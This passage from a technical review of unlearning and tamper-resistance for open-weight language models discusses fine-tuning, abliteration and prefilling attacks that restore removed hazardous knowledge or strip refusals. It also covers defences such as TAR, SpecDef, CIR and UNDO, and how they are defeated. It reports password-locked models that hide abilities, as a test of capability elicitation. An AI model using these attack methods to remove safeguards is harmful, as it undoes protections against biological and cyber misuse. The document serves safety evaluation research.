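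Most of this was probably recovery rather than new learning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50. Either is a tiny fraction of the training that produced the model.

Fine-tuning usually set an upper limit on what prompts could achieve. The better of full fine-tuning and LoRA matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a secret attack, which the UK AI Security Institute supplied and most of the team could not see, on 60 models. A developer who treated the fine-tuning result as a ceiling would therefore have been wrong about one model in 13, which is too often for a guarantee but far better than relying on known prompts.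 All 65 models came from the same original, and many were successive versions of one another, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering attacks predict which models are most vulnerable to prompts. The best predictors were the milder attacks, which disturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. Correlations with the secret attack were weaker, but they persisted for weight deletion and Wikipedia fine-tuning. The researchers then predicted each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and true results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

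The predictions carried over poorly to other tasks. On a different biology evaluation from the Institute, most tampering results added little predictive value once Che and colleagues accounted for the models' ordinary WMDP scores. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists tampering on WMDP will resist it on the tasks that matter for a threat model.

### Hidden abilities that the evaluators know about

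Nobody knows in advance how much ability an unlearned model retains, so a failed attack could mean either that the ability is gone or that the attack was too weak. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this ambiguity by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then testing whether fine-tuning could recover them.

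One definition distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition covers what users can get through an interface, but it leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, which a safety case for open weights has to include.

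Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. They did the same for mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU questions. They then tried to restore the models' full performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also recovered performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

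Fine-tuning on weaker examples worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, the models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their real ability, regardless of the number of examples. This matters if a model is more capable than the people or models that write its examples. Greenblatt and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, as a case where a low score would be weaker evidence of inability than it seemed.

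Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct attempts, so it needs a way to check answers but no good examples. It recovered most of the locked model's coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning could fail in the same way on an unlearned model that writes gibberish about virology, even if the model still has the knowledge.

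Locking a model by fine-tuning may also make it unusually easy to unlock. To check this, the researchers trained small models on an artificial task, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still not many. The main limitation is that a password is a very simple switch. Abilities that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to find, and none of these models had a defence against fine-tuning. The experiments therefore suggest only that if fine-tuning on good examples fails, a simple switch is probably not hiding the ability.

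### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers had filtered the pretraining data but had not unlearned anything from the model. A developer could apply the same procedure to an unlearned model.

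The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its general ability. They then trained it separately for biology and cybersecurity.

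For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions from public and internal datasets. They also trained it to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols, because it lagged furthest behind human experts on this task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string.

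They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek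 with web access.

Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the scores stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which the extra training did not fix.

Formally, these results are still lower bounds, but Wallace and colleagues did more than most to show that the scores had levelled off. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not help in biology, and none of the three other methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four points. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools for running the model were simple. They also acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents they had filtered out, might have taught the model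 more. An attacker can also use the same weights with better tools that appear later.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss. This bias makes gpt-oss look more capable by comparison, so their conclusion that its release added little risk is more cautious. But comparing each release only with what is already available would allow a series of small increases in risk to reach a dangerous level, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

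METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's test method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and part of the sixth, which was to provide clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores but cannot check whether they justify the judgement that it was below "High". METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

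### Dangerous skills from harmless knowledge

The gpt-oss results show that a model can know a lot about a field without being able to do everything an expert can. Conversely, a model may acquire a dangerous skill without having learned any dangerous facts. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as fairly localised information, such as a fact, and say that capabilities come from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A model that has unlearned a security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, which no developer would want to remove.

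If Barez and colleagues are right that a model can rebuild a skill from the knowledge it retains, a developer could remove every fact in the forget set and still have a dangerous model. The held-out-facts test could not reveal this, because it deliberately uses facts that a model cannot infer from one another. But their paper argues that this can happen without measuring it. How often and how reliably models can rebuild a skill probably depends on the skill and on how well the model reasons. A developer can investigate by giving the model whole tasks, with tools and reference material, instead of questions about single facts. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

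Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing information and controlling outputs are different goals. Retraining a model without the unwanted data is the most reliable way to remove it, but the model may still produce something similar by generalising from what remains. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data include people's holiday photographs. A user can also supply missing information in the prompt, or use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose.

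Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot guarantee what a model will or won't produce. A developer therefore can't argue in a safety case that a model is safe just because the hazardous documents have been removed. Removal could still support a safety case, since they accept that it may make similar outputs less likely, and the risk only needs to be low enough rather than zero.

Some later papers respond by narrowing the term. *Position* (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods whose result approximates a model retrained without the forget set. By this definition, a model could be perfectly unlearned and still assemble a dangerous skill from other text, because the retrained model could too. The definition also requires the model to lose any useful skill it owed to the forget set. A method that preserves such a skill would count as suppression or editing, however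 valuable the method was. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* uses the word more broadly, but its definition also applies only where removing a well-defined part of the training data would give a meaningful model for comparison. That part is hard to identify for a skill built from ordinary chemistry and programming.

*SoK* treats suppression as a reasonable alternative to removal. Suppression is better suited to a model behind an interface than to one with open weights. For both, whether the method is called suppression or removal matters less to a safety case than how well the model performs dangerous tasks under attack.

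### How much testing a release needs

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In a 2026 RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four approaches. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release.

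The obvious objection to this testing is that it is expensive. Casper and colleagues agree that nobody can afford to test every attack, and researchers do not yet know which attacks are redundant. A small developer could not repeat OpenAI's procedure, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend.

A basic fine-tuning test takes little compute. In Che and colleagues' experiments, most fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps, while gradient-based searches for effective attack strings ran the model thousands of times. A developer with enough compute to test a model with automated prompt attacks can therefore also fine-tune it briefly. Fine-tuning is also cheap for attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

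Developers can limit the testing they do by matching it to the risk and to the claim they want to make. If a few training steps on harmless biology restore an unlearned model's score, the claim that it lacks the knowledge has failed, and a larger test of that claim is unnecessary. A more extensive search is worthwhile when simple attacks fail, the model could give an attacker serious help if the knowledge were recovered, and the safety case depends on stronger attacks failing too.

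## Unlearning methods designed to resist recovery

A few training steps undo most ordinary unlearning methods, so researchers have designed others to withstand fine-tuning by an attacker. The best known are TAR, RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning, and all three have failed tests by other teams. CIR and UNDO are newer and have better results, but most of those results come from their own developers.

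### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearses the attack before release. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts hazardous text, and calculate which change to its weights would make it worse.
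3. Apply that change to the original model, along with another that preserves its behaviour on the retain set.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is an attack drawn from the simulated set $A_{\text{train}}$, and $a(\theta)$ are the weights after that attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text, and the two $\lambda$s balance resistance against usefulness. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, so it doesn't have to trace how all 64 steps depend on the starting weights, as an exact calculation would.

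The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When the developers rewarded a high prediction error, the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back to a low level. When they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

The developers then attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. After the attacks, WMDP biology accuracy averaged 35.2% with TAR, compared with 64.9% with RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep by an average of 10.6 points. Some attacks worked despite the low average, and Qi and colleagues later raised a TAR model above 60% by repeating the developers' own attacks. TAR was weakest against learning rates and fine-tuning methods unlike those in its simulated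 set. Its developers showed that they could patch a known weakness with more training, but after an open release the attacker chooses the method and the developer can no longer patch the model.

### Adding noise and flattening the loss

RepNoise tries to leave no harmful information for an attacker to recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a shift from keeping outputs safe to eliminating harmful information from the model's intermediate representations. During training, RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise and also makes that text harder to predict from each layer. According to *Representation Noising*, the noise alone was less effective than the two together. Training with the defence for more passes through the data made the model easier to attack.

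In 2025, Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to unlearning. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta)$$

If the loss is flat around the edited weights, a small update $\delta$ should not bring the knowledge back. This does not protect against an attacker who moves the weights further. Flatness may even help such an attacker, since a flat loss allows a higher learning rate before training becomes unstable.

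*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences on small models that had unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division. Both defences deteriorated significantly under longer fine-tuning, up to 500 steps.

### A sweep of learning rates

Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, ran a broader test with Zeng and colleagues in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They downloaded nine publicly available unlearned models, plus one from *Deep Ignorance* that had been pretrained on filtered data. They fine-tuned the unlearned models at five learning rates, with three random seeds each, for up to 510 steps of six examples. They stopped a run early if the model scored above 60% on WMDP biology or if its general text prediction broke down.

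The table shows the average number of steps some of the models needed to pass 60% accuracy. If none of a model's runs passed 60%, the table gives the final accuracy instead.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 | 33 |
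| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 | 66 |
| Pretrained on filtered data | 40.8% | not reported | 47.6% | 126 |

TAR looks excellent at the lowest learning rate, where 510 steps raised its accuracy by less than two points. At the two higher rates it lasted 66 steps, or about 400 examples. Adding SAM to NPO made it last only 3 steps longer at one of those rates and 17 steps longer at the other, and the 17-step difference is within the variation between seeds. Every method failed at one or more of the learning rates tested.

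The step counts include new learning as well as recovery, because the 60% mark is well above even the original model's starting score. The filtered model reached it in 126 steps, while the unlearned models in the table needed 23 to 66 at the same rate. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept something useful, but the filtered model has a different base and is only a rough control. Rosati and colleagues did not test UNDO, and they left out CIR because its developers had not released a model.

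### Why slowing an attacker has limits

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether any defence could make fine-tuning too slow to be useful. One option is to raise the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. In gradient descent, the highest learning rate with guaranteed progress is about $1/L$, where $L$ is the greatest curvature, so higher curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and therefore more of them. The two alternatives are less promising. Weights from which no small step helps the attacker are rare and hard to find, and moving the weights far from harmful ones doesn't work well because a pretrained model starts close to weights that suit many tasks.

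Their own method, SpecDef, raises it without changing what the model does. As a toy example, suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 1. A developer replaces that weight with two in a row, 10,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 1. If an attacker's update adds 0.001 to the smaller weight, the product jumps from 1 to 11. A normal learning rate therefore wrecks the model, while a rate low enough to avoid this may change the weights too little to have any effect.

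SpecDef does this to whole weight matrices. It multiplies their largest singular values, which are the largest factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs, and inserts extra layers to compensate. With a multiplier of 10,000 in five layers of an unlearned Llama, every fine-tuning run broke the model before it reached 60%. SpecDef hardly changed benchmark scores before fine-tuning.

An attacker who understands the trick can undo it, most simply by merging each altered layer with its compensating layer, as one could multiply 10,000 by 0.0001 in the toy example. Rosati and colleagues prove that hiding these pairs would not stop an attacker, who could spread a large multiplier $\alpha$ over $k$ layers so that each has only $\alpha^{1/k}$. A multiplier of a billion becomes about 178 when spread over four layers. In their experiment, adding three layers to a model with one protected layer defeated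 a multiplier of a billion, and 30 steps of fine-tuning then took the model to 61%. When SpecDef covered every layer of a small model with a multiplier of ten million, the attack made the model about ten times larger, but each training step took less than three times as long.

The proof covers methods that slow training by raising curvature, under fairly standard assumptions about the network. It does not rule out removing knowledge from a model, since restoring normal training speed does not supply missing facts. Rosati and colleagues think methods like SpecDef could still prevent people from removing safeguards by accident. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and the freedom to fine-tune is one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model.

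### Sparing what other knowledge shares

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning fails because it is too general. Unlearning could make "Paris" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of France by removing the fact, for example, or by damaging the model's representation of "capital". They found that the weight update that unlearned Paris affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact. An attacker's text uses the same general representations, so fine-tuning on it repairs them and restores the original fact.

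CIR removes the shared part from each update. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation $\mathbf{a}$ entering the layer and the gradient at its output. CIR first removes the part of the activation along the average direction $\mathbf{m}$, then the parts along the 24 directions $\mathbf{p}_i$ in which activations vary most:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{m})\,\mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

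CIR treats the gradient the same way, with 36 directions, and multiplies what is left to get the update. The assumption is that whatever many passages have in common is not specific to the hazardous fact. CIR filters the update itself, whereas the minor-components method of Xiao and colleagues filters activations before computing the loss. Sondej and Yang pair CIR with MLP Breaking.

In 50 unlearning runs, they also noted the point at which the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually reversed only the forgetting that came after this point. They therefore stop CIR when the loss on general text has risen by 0.1%. Deeb and Roger allowed about 5% damage in their tests, which may help explain why so much knowledge came back.

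Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced post-attack biology accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method they tried. The ratio is so large partly because the older method barely reduced accuracy. If CIR lowered it by 32 points, for example, the older method lowered it by only 0.4. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, which are easier to interpret, MLP Breaking with CIR also kept accuracy after fine-tuning far below the original model's. Both teams fine-tuned on other facts from the same field. CIR is designed to resist that attack, so these results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has the forgotten material itself.

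Scale is another open question. The main experiments covered 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang expect real protection to require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Unlearning a fact in one language may also leave it partly intact in others. In a smaller model, an ordinary unlearning update for the English sentence about Paris carried over about half as strongly to German and Spanish, but only 16% as strongly to Russian and 4% to Portuguese. A developer would probably have to unlearn each fact in several languages.

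### Rebuilding the model from its outputs

UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) grew out of an experiment on whether a model will resist relearning if its outputs match those of a control that never learned the material. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities until it matched them almost exactly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the control learned it. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

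Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. In this experiment it transferred the behaviour of the control, whereas the bilingual model's hidden Korean had survived in its weights. A developer could therefore unlearn something in the usual way and distil the result into a fresh model. That means training a model from scratch, so UNDO starts from a damaged copy instead:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

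$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The copy is undamaged when $\alpha$ is 0, while an $\alpha$ of 0.6 shrinks the weights to 40% of their size before the noise is added. The developer then distils the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the retained performance.

Damaging the model more makes it more resistant to recovery, but the damage then takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute as the retraining. That compute is in addition to what the developer already spent on training the original model. RMU, by comparison, takes a few hundred training steps. Unlike retraining on filtered data, UNDO requires the developer to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also adds little cost if the developer already plans to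 distil the model to make it cheaper to run.

The results on WMDP are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha$ at 0.25 and no noise, and distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Resistance to relearning improved, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute this, plausibly, to the short distillation. The strongest evidence for UNDO therefore comes from very small models and from skills that are easier to separate from other skills than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

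Distillation also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the skills to forget and only 62% on those to keep. Distilling that model gave weaker results than distilling one unlearned by a better method.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

A model that resists fine-tuning may still be easy to attack in other ways. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that involve no training. Abliteration finds the direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and removes it from the weights. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a few compliant words. They tested these attacks mainly on TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

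Across several models and benchmarks, the attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 97%. On one benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration raised it from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. These are the attacker's best results, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of abliteration on every request and counted a success if any worked. But when they chose ten versions in advance using other requests, they still reached 85% of that success rate on average.

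TAR did better, but some of the attacks may have failed because the model itself was weaker. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. In another experiment on the same base model and benchmark, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

Kuo and colleagues measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, not whether they had lost a field of knowledge. SEAM includes an unlearning step that makes harmful replies less probable, but its main purpose, like that of this version of TAR, is to make refusals last. The experiments show that a developer can't use resistance to fine-tuning as evidence of resistance to weight edits or prompts. Because they tested refusals, they don't show that unlearned knowledge returns without fine-tuning, although Łucki and colleagues showed this for RMU. Kuo and colleagues also trained models against simulated abliteration.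 This lowered abliteration's success rate on Llama from 99% to 65%, but did not protect against fine-tuning.

### Facts that other question formats reveal

Proud and Fram tested whether any existing method could remove a capability after training, survive an attack and leave related skills intact, and found none that could. They used harmless subjects, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl, as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge.

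In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the copies about each one, for example whether Toronto is the capital of Canada. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

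An attacker would have gained little from this. Over all 159 questions, the defended models picked the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment is still good evidence that the facts had survived in the defended models.

RMU left a similar gap between test results. The deepest edits, at layer 27, reduced accuracy to between 47% and 60% when Proud and Fram compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer as a completion, but the models' responses to yes-or-no questions still identified the right answer for every fact. All 24 versions of RMU tried on geography also damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram's limits allowed.

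Proud and Fram found the same pattern with invented facts about film directors when they tested a defence meant to mislead attackers about which direction carries refusal. Abliteration still removed the refusals. The attacked models then named the right director at most 46% of the time, but ranked the right one first among four on at least 94% of questions. This comparison is weaker because the two tests used different questions and they had selected attacks that preserved the ability to recognise answers.

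### A skill that collapses or comes back

Proud and Fram tested the model's Perl programs by running them. With RMU applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of problems solved fell slowly from 94% to 45.5% by step 367, then dropped to 11.4% within six steps. RepNoise was even more abrupt. In all eight runs, a large part of the remaining skill disappeared in a single step, and further training lowered the pass rate in Bash, another programming language, by more than 20 points, exceeding the limit of 10.

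Such drops make it hard to know when to stop unlearning. The developer could track the probability the model assigns to correct Perl code, which takes less work than running programs, but this measure didn't reliably show how much ability the model had lost. At similar thresholds, RepNoise had destroyed most of the model's working Perl, while NPO had destroyed only 8–15% of it.

Edits to fewer layers were easier to control. Proud and Fram ran RMU five times on each of several sets of layers, looking for a checkpoint where the model had lost about half its Perl ability without too much damage to other abilities. They found one in all five runs when they edited only layer 6, but in at most two of five when they edited more layers. However, fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl ability in all of these single-layer models. When they instead tried to stop the all-layer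 edit during training, damage to Bash came before the intended loss of Perl in three of five runs. In five new runs with Bash added to the retain set, this happened every time.

The number of layers may not be the cause. Changing which layers RMU edits also changes the edit's position in the network and its strength, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

### Edits lost in rounding

Even rounding to bf16, the 16-bit format that developers often use for released models, may erase smaller edits to the weights. Converting a weight from 32 bits to bf16 erases changes smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of its value.

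In early runs that used gradient ascent and SimNPO to unlearn Perl, the drop in the probability of correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than in the models during training.

Rounding can also undo most of the recovery from an attack that uses a low learning rate. When Proud and Fram fine-tuned a Perl-unlearned model on eight examples at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, rounding the weights to 16 bits erased about 82% of the recovered skill, with a wide margin of error. At $10^{-5}$ and above, nearly all of the recovery survived in the runs they could measure, so an attacker can avoid this loss by raising the learning rate. The number of weight changes erased does not predict the effect on behaviour. In another test, rounding erased 37–41% of the individual weight changes that had removed a model's refusals, but the model's behaviour stayed almost the same.

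### Finding the knowledge before editing it

Proud and Fram also tried to locate the knowledge first, hoping to delete it without harming anything else. None of the four methods clearly beat editing without a target:

- *Splitting a small model's weights into components.* They looked for components whose removal would delete one fact and nothing else. Weak edits left the fact in place and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text, even on the facts used to choose the components.
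- *Splitting only some layers of Qwen3-1.7B.* Deleting the chosen components lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged related facts. Untargeted RMU removed about 70 points, although Proud and Fram did not check the damage at that depth.
- *Editing features linked to a concept, such as Harry Potter.* These edits resisted attacks that restored most of the comparable RMU models. But so did several edits to randomly chosen features, so the location may not have been the reason.
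- *Resetting the input vectors of 140 words.* This cut recall of the related facts to 6%. Copying the vectors from a similar model restored it to about 80%, but the copied vectors carry facts of their own. Most names in larger models also lack a dedicated vector to reset.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training currently cannot support a safety case for open weights on its own. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they did not test real hazardous workflows. They also did not test TAR, CIR or UNDO, so the conclusion is better supported for common methods than for the newest ones. Their negative result on harmless facts is still some evidence about hazardous knowledge, since there is little reason to expect a method that can't cleanly remove knowledge of Perl to work on virology.

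### Selectivity, durability and redundancy

TAR and UNDO both gained resistance on WMDP but lost some general ability. The Perl experiments may reflect the same trade-off, since narrow edits spared other skills but were reversed after eight examples, while broad edits damaged Bash. However, Proud and Fram did not report attacks on the broadly edited Perl models, so their results do not show that broad edits last longer.

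CIR is evidence against a strict trade-off between making forgetting last and limiting damage to the model. Sondej and Yang found that forgetting lasted when it did almost no damage and was reversed when it did more. Damaging shared representations may therefore not make forgetting more durable, because training on any related text can repair them. This need not contradict the Perl results. CIR worked on separate facts, each of which may have something specific to target. Perl shares loops, variables and functions with Python and Bash, so a method that excludes everything they share may have little left to edit. UNDO avoids this problem by damaging the whole model and then using compute to repair it.

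Redundant storage could explain part of this. If many components store the same skill, a partial edit should be easy to reverse, and the skill should collapse suddenly once too few of them are left. But some of the broadly edited models were producing cut-off or empty replies by the time the skill collapsed, which suggests a more general breakdown. Redundancy also does not explain the damage to Bash, which more likely comes from editing components that serve several skills.

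A blocked readout explains the quick recovery at least as well as spare copies of the skill do. An edit at layer 6 could leave the skill intact but scramble the information that later layers need, and the facts that reappeared in yes-or-no questions had clearly not been erased. An evaluator could test this explanation by removing the direction that the edit added, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU. If the model then wrote working Perl again without any training, spare copies would not be needed to explain the recovery.

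## Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data

If a developer removes from the pretraining data every passage that a hazardous fact would help the model predict, no part of the network learns the fact. There are then no copies for an unlearning edit to miss and no blocked answer for an attacker to release. The model is like the one in the earlier toy example that never learned the fact and had to gain the full lead.

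Real filters miss some passages, and a model may infer some of the removed information from the remaining text. An attacker can also teach the model the rest. The case for filtering therefore depends on how good the filter is and how much effort that teaching takes.

### The filtering procedure

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a filter for hazardous biology and published most of its details in *Deep Ignorance*. They defined what to filter by example, using the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set as text to remove and 66,360 papers on general biology as text to keep. They therefore did not have to write down where acceptable biology ends, but a developer would have to before a real release.

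The researchers searched for the target text with a list of keywords, which needs no expensive hardware. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the forget-set papers, then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if forget-set papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks.

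The list is broad and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

A classifier can then pick out the harmless ones to keep. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Their original examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge may appear on the web in a news article or an exam. The team therefore had one language model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams, and another label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier scores each chunk of a document and rejects the whole document if any score exceeds a threshold.

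A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score was enough to reject a document. At a threshold of 0.5, the two steps together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Their "strong" filter has no classifier and removes everything the keyword list flags, which was 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. If the classifier was roughly right at 0.5, nearly nine in ten of those documents were harmless.

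When O'Brien and colleagues filtered with the classifier, they replaced the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse at biology simply because it had trained on less scientific text. They also repeated a little of the data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

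The last step is to train the model from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then, in a phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. One run took about five days on 128 H100 chips. Building and applying the full two-step filter added 0.83% to the computation, and about half of that addition came from generating example documents for the classifier.

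### WMDP questions that a model can guess

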